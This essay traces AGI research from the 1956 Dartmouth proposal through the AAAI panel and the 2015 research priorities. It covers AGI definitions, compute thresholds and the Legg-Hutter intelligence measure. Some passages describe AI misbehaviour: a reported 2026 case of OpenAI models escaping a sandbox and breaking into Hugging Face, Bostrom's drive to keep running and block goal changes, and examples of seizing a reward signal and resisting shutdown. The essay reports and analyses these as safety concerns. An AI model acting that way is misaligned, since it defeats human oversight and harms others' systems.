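# AGI Research in Universities and Companies, and Near-Term and Long-Term Concerns in AI Policy

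## General and narrow AI, academic and applied research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above roughly human level. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, and they disagree about whether any existing system meets one. When the term first came into use, around 2000, a few small university groups did most AGI research, and governments could treat AGI as a question for the distant future. Companies now build the most capable AI systems, and legislatures have passed laws specifically for those systems.

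That change raises three questions. Who does AGI research now? Do the harms of AI systems already in use need different governance from the dangers people expect of much more capable ones? Why have governments given one so much more attention than the other? The answers depend on the meaning of a few terms that people often use loosely.

### Narrow, general-purpose and frontier

Narrow AI does one task, or a few very similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, is also narrow. It plays the board game Go better than any human but can't do unrelated tasks, such as preparing a tax return.

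A narrow system can still be highly capable, because breadth and skill are separate scales. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. It contrasts this with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were already general but could barely put a sentence together.

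A general-purpose model learns from broad data and has many uses. One example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. It writes letters, debugs software and summarizes contracts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it, which for GPT-5 is ChatGPT, with its chat window, web access and filters. A model with a single defined job is not general-purpose. European Union guidelines give weather modeling as a likely example, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

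A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. GPT-6 Astra was one when OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 specialized chips, in the company's largest training run up to then, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Why people disagree about whether AGI exists

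AGI is harder to illustrate with an example than the first three terms, because whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition.

Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Gubrud meant machines that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Since then, some people have lowered the standard and others have raised it. Early definitions included physical jobs such as fixing a car. When robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones among those, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Meanwhile, Musser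 found, many people had begun to use "AGI" to mean intelligence well beyond the human level.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Evidence that a system meets this definition would have to come largely from workplaces. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention autonomy or work. A model that beat everyone at exam questions but did nothing until a user gave it a task might meet this looser definition but not the charter's.

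*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. It divides cognition into ten components, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth ten points. A system must score all 100 points to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's scores are still instructive. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Under this definition, a system that scores zero on one component cannot be AGI, however well it does on the others.

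In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a set of performance levels for AI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "Competent" AGI as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" requires the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging". The researchers did not specify which tasks to test or how many of them make a system general, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the levels treat breadth as either present or absent, and they propose five degrees of it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes.

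The group of humans that AI systems are compared with also keeps changing. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used skilled adults, while Hendrycks and colleagues used a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Morris, now propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system could comfortably match that sample and still fall short of skilled adults.

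Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current language models already qualify as general intelligence. As Erika Johnson explains their reasoning for the University of California, no human knows everything or masters every field, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery. The researchers instead accumulate evidence of intelligence, as we do with other people, in three tiers: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems; and revolutionary discoveries. They say the best models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

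Not all the philosophers replying in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were persuaded. Daniel Story pointed out that the four researchers start from a definition based on the tasks humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centered bias. Tim Maudlin argued that how a machine produces its answers must also count as evidence, because a big enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, would give all the right outputs with no intelligence. If he is right, his argument also applies to OpenAI's charter, the DeepMind ladder and the hundred-point test, which are all based on results. The objection probably matters less for governance, because a machine that takes over someone's job or breaks into a hospital's computers has much the same effect whatever happens inside it.

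Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used rival definitions of AGI to test the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed where the definition covered only task performance, failed under the psychological approach, and could not be settled under the economic one without evidence that machines were actually replacing labor. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may not hold for newer systems. Whether a system counts as AGI still depends on the definition, however. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, he left users to decide whether the new model met the definition. Two listeners could therefore agree on what the model could do and still disagree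 about whether it was AGI.

### Training compute

A law needs a more measurable threshold than that, so legislators who want to regulate the most capable models have usually based their rules on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions, and the total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), measures the scale of the training.

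The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, EU law presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and extra duties apply. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10²⁶, as set out in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold, while a hundred thousand such chips at full speed would take less than twelve days.

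Developers can usefully estimate compute before training starts, but it is only a proxy for capability. The Commission therefore lets a company argue that its model exceeds the threshold but lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate. A newer difficulty is that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer while answering, as Bengio and colleagues found. California's threshold counts the compute used for refinement, but neither threshold counts the compute a model uses once it is in use.

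### Two meanings of "academic"

"Academic research" can mean research based in universities, but "academic" can also mean having no practical consequence, as when a lawyer calls a point academic because the case has already settled. An official who dismissed AGI as an academic subject twenty years ago could have meant either, and one description can stop being true of AGI research while the other stays true.

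A closely related distinction is between basic research, which aims at understanding and has no particular use in view, and applied research, which starts from a use. Plenty of research doesn't fit a division that places basic work in universities and applied work in companies.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, drew on decades of psychology and neuroscience to list ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, on which one might compare machines with people. This work yields no product, and a psychology department could have taken on the same task. Universities also do applied work. In 2025, researchers at the University of Edinburgh published a system that lets a robotic arm take a spoken request, look over a kitchen and make a cup of coffee, adapting when something gets in its way. Other cases fit the expected pattern of academic research at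 universities and applied research at companies. Chen and colleagues are university researchers asking what intelligence is, and GPT-6 Astra is a company's product.

Basic research can be useful. For example, Burnell and colleagues want their measurements to help policymakers judge how close AGI is. It is clearer to use "academic" only for research done at universities, and to say "of no practical use" when that is the criticism.

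Where AI research is done affects who funds it and who decides whether to publish it. In an early example, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it was publishing most of its AI research, but that it expected to publish less in the future because of safety and security concerns.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

Near-term concerns are problems with AI systems that people already use or will soon use. Examples include an employer's screening program that marks down applicants from one ethnic group, and a fake intimate picture made with an image generator and shared without the victim's consent.

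Long-term concerns are problems that people expect from much more capable AI. The best known is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Another is the rapid replacement of human workers in most occupations, which is roughly what would happen if employers adopted a system that met OpenAI's charter definition of AGI.

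The labels "near-term" and "long-term" refer to time, but in practice they also carry assumptions about capability (modest systems now, powerful ones later) and certainty (documented harm now, conjecture later). Timing, capability and certainty don't always match. In July 2026 it became public that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI evading control is the standard long-term concern, and this was a present-day case, though far smaller than the permanent loss of control in the definition. A long-term problem could also arise without any great leap in capability, if people spent decades relying on ordinary AI for more and more decisions until nobody was really in charge. Researchers criticized the labels in detail between 2018 and 2021, but the labels remain in common use.

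Policy attention is the time, law-making, staff and money that governments give to an issue. Public worry and press coverage can bring it about, but they are not the same thing. Some of it is limited, since a committee that spends an afternoon on software used in hiring cannot spend the same afternoon on loss of control of AI. But one concern does not always gain at the other's expense, because alarm about AI can lead a government to hire more people and hold more hearings on the whole subject.

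The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition omits these subjects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, and describes itself as a complement to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. The change could mean that near-term concerns are receiving less attention, or it could be a sensible division of labor. Determining which would require examining how the other bodies treated the omitted subjects.

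## 1956 to 2008: from the field's main aim to a small academic specialty

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for funds to bring ten men to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. These are general abilities, so the founders were pursuing what people now call AGI, though the term did not appear until four decades later.

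Of the four applicants, John McCarthy (Dartmouth) and Marvin Minsky (Harvard) worked at universities, while Nathaniel Rochester (IBM) and Claude Shannon (Bell Telephone Laboratories) worked at companies. Over the next two decades, universities led the research, mainly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in the United States and Edinburgh in Britain. Much of the American funding came from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which at first attached few conditions.

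The applicants expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a summer, which is less than people often suppose they promised. They also thought that the main obstacle was programming and that a shortage of computing power mattered less. That judgment now looks wrong, at least for the method that eventually worked, because the frontier models of the 2020s needed enormous amounts of computing power.

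Researchers soon made bolder predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had brought a theorem-proving program to Dartmouth, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. According to a later Scientific American article, Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky later said that the magazine that originally printed his forecasts had misquoted him, but Simon's predictions are in his own publications.

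### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked in a 1965 paper what would happen after the field's founders succeeded. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

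The weak step in Good's argument is the one from "better" to "explosion". His definition guarantees that the machine can improve on human designs, but not that the improvements stay large. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2, and progress flattens out. If each gain is bigger than the last, the total has no such ceiling. The argument depends on which case is more realistic, and nobody in 1965 had evidence about that. Good's proviso about docility is an early statement of the worry about loss of control. It had little effect on policy at the time, since such machines did not exist and the field was about to run into trouble building much simpler ones.

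### The retreat

Many early AI programs searched for a solution by trying the possible first steps, then the possible steps after those, until they reached one. This works for a puzzle with few options but fails for most real problems. With 30 possible steps at each stage, there are about 590 trillion ten-step sequences, and a computer checking a million of them per second would need almost 19 years. Researchers call this rapid growth in the number of sequences combinatorial explosion. The Dartmouth applicants knew that trying every answer was inefficient and had listed the size of calculations as a topic for study, but the problem remained.

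Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review it. His report, published in 1973, divided AI into three kinds of work: practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that was largely the building of general-purpose robots. Lighthill found value in the automation and the brain modeling, but very little in the bridge. He wrote that no part of the field had made the impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed combinatorial explosion for much of the disappointment.

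McCarthy objected that the three categories left out what AI researchers were actually doing, which was studying how problem solving works without making a product or modeling a brain. This was a fair criticism of the categories, but it didn't answer the complaint about results. The council cut most of its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities.

American funding fell too, partly for different reasons. In 1966 a government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most funding for it ended. In 1969 Congress restricted military research money to projects with a direct military purpose, which made it harder for ARPA to fund open-ended work. Lighthill's report therefore explains the British cuts better than the American ones. Officials in both countries debated whether AI deserved public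 money, and had no obvious reason to regulate machines that they had just heard could do very little.

This was the first of two slumps known as "AI winters". A boom in narrow programs called expert systems came between them. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude this". MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify the likely bacteria in a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to work out which parts each customer's computer order needed, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Neither system could do the other's job. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain because staff had to keep adding and correcting rules by hand. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in the late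 1980s, and a second winter followed. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program begun in 1982 with much more general ambitions, ended about a decade later without achieving them.

Most researchers then stayed with problems on which they could show progress. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on AGI theory, Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel describe two views of this change. Its defenders say that AI became more rigorous, replacing intuition with theorems and experiments, and toy examples with real applications. Its critics, including Wang and Goertzel, say that the field broke into fragments that nobody could combine into a general system. These views can both be true, because a field can become more rigorous while giving up its original aim.

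### Respectability

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who had worked on AI since the early 1960s, thought professional caution was part of the explanation. He had heard colleagues say that critics used to mock AI for being showy and that the field had since made solid progress, so "let us not risk losing our respectability". He thought this led researchers to concentrate on "weak AI", which helps people think, and move away from "strong AI", the attempt to build machines with human-level intelligence. Nilsson didn't share the caution. In *Routes to the Summit*, he compared human-level AI to an unconquered mountain, very hard to climb but worth attempting.

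A researcher could want AGI, believe it possible, and still sensibly spend a whole career on something else. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI throughout its first sixty years. But a doctoral student has a few years to produce a result, and reviewers of papers and grants need some way to judge it. If a speech recognizer's error rate falls from 20 percent to 15 percent, everyone can see the improvement. It is much harder to show that a program is 5 percent of the way to general intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) found that tests for the finished goal were fairly easy to propose, such as having a robot graduate from a university, but measures of partial progress remained controversial.

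Caution about reputation was also reasonable. The earlier predictions had failed, and researchers in unrelated parts of AI had lost funding along with the people who made those predictions. But this caution discouraged good long-term projects as well as bad promises, because the two looked the same to reviewers.

### A new name and a first conference

The people who kept working on general systems needed a way to distinguish their work from the rest of the field. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel described most AI of the time as narrow, citing programs for chess playing, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving. They acknowledged that some of these programs were extremely successful.

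That chapter opened a book whose working title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives in about 2002. Shane Legg, who had previously worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but preferred it to "strong AI", partly because the opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built good narrow systems. "Strong AI" also had a different meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. The word "general" had the advantage of recalling general intelligence in psychology, the common factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

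In August 2002, before the book appeared, the entrepreneur Peter Voss used "AGI" in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) for a system that could acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills and improve its abilities by directing its own learning. Goertzel dates the finished book to 2005, but its copyright date is 2007. In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin presented the name as a label for existing work that had kept a very low profile, and quoted Minsky's complaint that AI had so far produced "dumb specialists in small domains".

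About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop, held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, according to Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, since updated). They disagreed about the definition of AGI and how to build it, but agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole. The introduction to the workshop's proceedings answered eight common objections, including that AGI was impossible, too early to try, hype or dangerous. In one reply, Wang and Goertzel explained that by "general" they meant a machine with the potential to solve a problem in any domain "given proper experience", not one that could already solve every problem.

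The first full AGI conference was held at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. Wang explains that AGI researchers set up their own meetings because mainstream AI did not widely accept their approach. Several prominent mainstream researchers had also called for more work on general systems, the field's original goal, around the time of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth in July 2006. Five of the ten original participants attended that conference.

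By 2008, AGI was an academic specialty in that it had a conference and edited books, and would soon have a journal. It was less clearly university research. Wang taught at Temple University, but Goertzel and Voss ran small companies, and Goertzel and Pennachin gave a small private institute in Maryland as their affiliation on their chapter. All of these organizations had far less money than the companies that later built frontier models.

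### The core AGI hypothesis

The community was united by a belief about method, which Goertzel named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. Goertzel (2023) restates it in *Generative AI vs. AGI* as the claim that creating and studying AI with broad scope and strong generalization is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying AI with much narrower scope and weaker generalization. Generalization here means applying what a system has learned to situations very unlike those it learned from.

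The argument for the hypothesis is that a specialized program cannot adapt when its task changes. If someone altered the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but engineers would have to modify Deep Blue. Adding a second program for the new rules would not help with the next change. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers therefore thought that bundling specialized systems together could not produce general intelligence. These researchers usually began with a design for the whole system or a single core technique they could extend. The alternative view was that narrow research would still lead to general intelligence, because methods good enough for one hard task would also work for many others.

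The general-purpose models that appeared later partly support each side. They came from mainstream machine learning, specifically from work on predicting text, which engineers had long used for narrow purposes such as speech recognition. The companies that built them did not need a separate science of general intelligence. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis as a claim about which research program would produce broad systems. But the companies achieved that breadth by training one model on a very broad range of material, not by bundling a chess program with a translator and a medical adviser. The AGI researchers' doubts about bundling have held up better than their expectation that general systems would need designs very different from the mainstream's.

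Goertzel himself said in 2023 that the models then available were not general. He called them "closed-scope" because they could do a broader range of tasks than any individual human, but only kinds of tasks that people had already demonstrated in material on the Internet. He argued that human intelligence is more open-ended, which is how people came to do things that nobody knew how to do a century ago. He concluded that incrementally improving such models was not a practical route to human-level AGI with the computing power anyone could realistically obtain.

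Some later results count against that conclusion. GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and later models have made original discoveries in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such models can do only what people have already shown how to do. But GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the sort of gap Goertzel had in mind.

He thought language models could form a large part of an AGI, and his prediction covered only "contemporary" ones, which excluded future models with radically new elements, such as a different learning algorithm. The category did include systems that add other software, as long as the language model remains in charge, so the successes of a language model that uses a calculator or a search engine count against his prediction. Deciding whether a change to the model itself is "radical" is much harder, and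 without a rule set in advance, someone could defend the core hypothesis against almost any result.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Some of the community's work was theoretical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence so that one could in principle compare a person, a dog and a chess computer on the same scale. Legg was then at a Swiss research institute and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. They collected expert definitions and reduced them to one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns each part of this into mathematics:

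Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game. It is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next.
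- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require the total never to exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that satisfy this limit and whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

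The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter based this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also gives the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On an IQ test, 10 is the correct answer because it follows the simpler pattern, and the weights are meant to reward agents for preferring simpler patterns too.

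A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first two, the agent repeatedly chooses left or right. The first choice brings no reward, and later ones can bring 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. "Left" rewards the agent whenever it chooses left. "Alternate" rewards it whenever it changes from its previous choice. "Chess" gives a reward of 1 for winning a game. If their complexities were 2, 3 and 10 bits (real ones would be much larger), their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024.

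One agent, a simple learner, begins by choosing right, left, left. The second choice earns 1/2 in both Left and Alternate. The third earns 1/4 in Left but nothing in Alternate, and this difference identifies the game, so the learner collects every later reward. Its total is 1 in Left and 3/4 in Alternate, but it cannot play chess. The chess program always wins at chess, but its moves earn nothing in the other games.

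| Agent | Left (weight 1/4) | Alternate (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.344 |
| Always chooses left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Chooses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

The learner's total is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 3/4 + 1/1,024 × 0, or about 0.344. The chess program comes last, below an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter wanted this kind of result. They argued that Deep Blue should score below even a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue could not use the simplest pattern outside chess.

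By the same arithmetic, mastering chess as well would raise the learner's total by only about 0.3 percent. This is a weakness of the measure, because difficult skills that people value count for far less than trivial games. Legg and Hutter admitted that they did not know how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses, and that some learning algorithms might do comparatively well.

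The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Even someone who accepts the principle has to decide what counts as simple, and that depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter replied that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable choice. But even a few bits can change the scores a great deal. If a different machine described Chess in 2 bits and Left in 10, the chess program would score 0.25 and the learner only about 0.095. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that scores on the measure depend entirely on the choice of machine, which undermines the claim that the measure is universal.

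Nobody can compute the measure exactly, even after choosing a machine. E contains infinitely many environments, but the worse problem is that no program can calculate K, the Kolmogorov complexity, for every string of symbols. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. A programmer could put it inside a program of perhaps 11,000 bits that checks one string after another until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print it, so the original program cannot exist.

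Trying all the shorter programs one by one doesn't avoid the problem, because some will run for a very long time and no general method can determine which of them will eventually stop and print the right answer. A researcher who finds a short description of an environment therefore knows that the environment's complexity is no higher than the length of that description, but may never know whether a shorter one exists.

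Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of environments, and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used the same measure to build a test, which he gave to people, with problems such as continuing the letter sequence a, d, g, j. But people taking his test only make predictions, and never have to act and deal with the consequences. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness published a test closer to the original definition, in which learning programs interacted with thousands of randomly generated environments.

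## 2008 to 2017: AI concerns are divided into near-term and long-term

In 2008, the year of the first full AGI conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional association for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's president at the time, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, wanted leading researchers to examine growing public anxiety about intelligent machines. AAAI asked the panel to report on the "myths and potential realities" of that anxiety and to consider whether research needed guidelines.

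### The AAAI panel

Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, divided the panel into three groups. The first examined the pace of progress in AI and the possibility of losing control of AI. The second looked at shorter-term challenges, such as privacy and getting programs to explain their reasoning. The third considered ethical and legal questions, including who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

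*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panelists were generally skeptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They still wanted more research on understanding and checking the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". But the group on pace and control proposed telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and recommended a "re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges".

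The panel did not sort concerns by how well documented they were. The shorter-term group discussed malware that could learn about its victims over a long period and then attack them, although the panel knew of no such case. Such malware was conjecture, like the intelligence explosion, but researchers could picture it as a modest extension of existing programs. The panel also associated the long-term worries with lay people, futurists and science fiction, which made those worries easier for professionals to dismiss.

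The panelists met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism but thought the situations were very different. The biologists faced an urgent problem and had recently paused some of their experiments, while AI researchers were openly disappointed by how slowly their field was progressing.

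About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, and reported that many AI researchers had since changed their minds. The main reason was that machine perception was starting to work. On a popular image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people, according to the National Science and Technology Council's White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

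In 2014, Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year program of studies covering both kinds of concern, with a new report every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) suggested 18 topics, including privacy, jobs, weapons and loss of control. Horvitz thought loss of control deserved study even if the fears proved unwarranted, because research could then reassure people. He also expected that delays in putting useful AI into hospitals and cars would remain a bigger problem than the dangers some people had raised.

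### *Superintelligence* and the 2015 research priorities

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case for long-term concern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarizes two of the book's main claims. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. For example, a very intelligent machine built to make paperclips would not decide that this goal was silly and switch to making art. The second is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Whatever a machine is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it acquires resources, improves itself, keeps running and prevents anyone from changing its goal. A machine much more capable than people could therefore come into conflict with them without any malice.

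The orthogonality thesis shows only that a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is possible. How likely it is depends on what engineers build and how well they can specify what they want. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected that highly capable AI could consist of many specialized tools rather than a single agent pursuing a goal. Bostrom answered that people would have strong incentives to make those tools more general, because a more general system could take over more of their work.

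Bostrom wrote that his argument did not assume an AI breakthrough was close, or that anyone could predict when one would happen. But he used more alarming imagery in a passage quoted by BioEdge (2025), comparing humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" who don't know when it will go off but can hear "a faint ticking sound".

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, brought together AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. They helped draft a research agenda that became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016) sets out the agenda, which *AI Magazine* first published in 2015. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard AI textbook, so it was hard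 to attribute these concerns to outsiders.

Their short-term list begins with economic questions about which jobs machines will take over and in what order, whether inequality will grow, and which policies might help. It then covers law and ethics, including privacy, autonomous weapons, and liability for self-driving cars. It ends with four areas of computer science, which are also the headings of the long-term list.

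| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proving that a self-driving car obeys its safety rules | Proving that a system stays safe after rewriting itself many times |
| Validity | Are those the right requirements? | A robot vacuum cleaner that must pick up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt and picks it up again | A very capable system that takes control of its own reward signal |
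| Security | Can anyone tamper with it? | Keeping hackers out | Containing a system that might itself cause harm outside |
| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? | Passing control between an automated car and its driver | Designing a system that does not resist shutdown |

Verification is not enough, because the requirements can be wrong. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behavior satisfies these requirements". The vacuum cleaner could pass such a proof even though its designers wanted a clean floor and asked for something else.

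Some long-term problems have no close short-term equivalent. Suppose a program may rewrite itself only after proving that its new version will reason reliably. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The program therefore can't show that a successor using the same system is trustworthy in the obvious way, by proving that the system is consistent. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this difficulty.

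The long-term list also contains only research topics. Every question for a legislature, such as whether to change minimum wages or ban autonomous weapons, is in the short-term list. A government that accepted the whole agenda in 2015 could therefore have dealt with the long-term concerns just by funding computer science research.

Russell and colleagues justified that funding by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down. Their argument required only a "non-negligible" chance that general AI would succeed in the foreseeable future. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 300 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $1,000, so insurance at around that price is reasonable. Unlike insurance, which pays out whenever there is a fire, safety research helps only if it works. Its value depends on the chance of the disaster, the size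 of the loss, and how much the research would reduce that chance. Even a large risk would not justify research done too early to achieve anything.

### Ng, Crawford and Etzioni

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made much the same objection. He had been a member of the 2008–09 panel, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People on Mars might be dying of pollution in a few hundred years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

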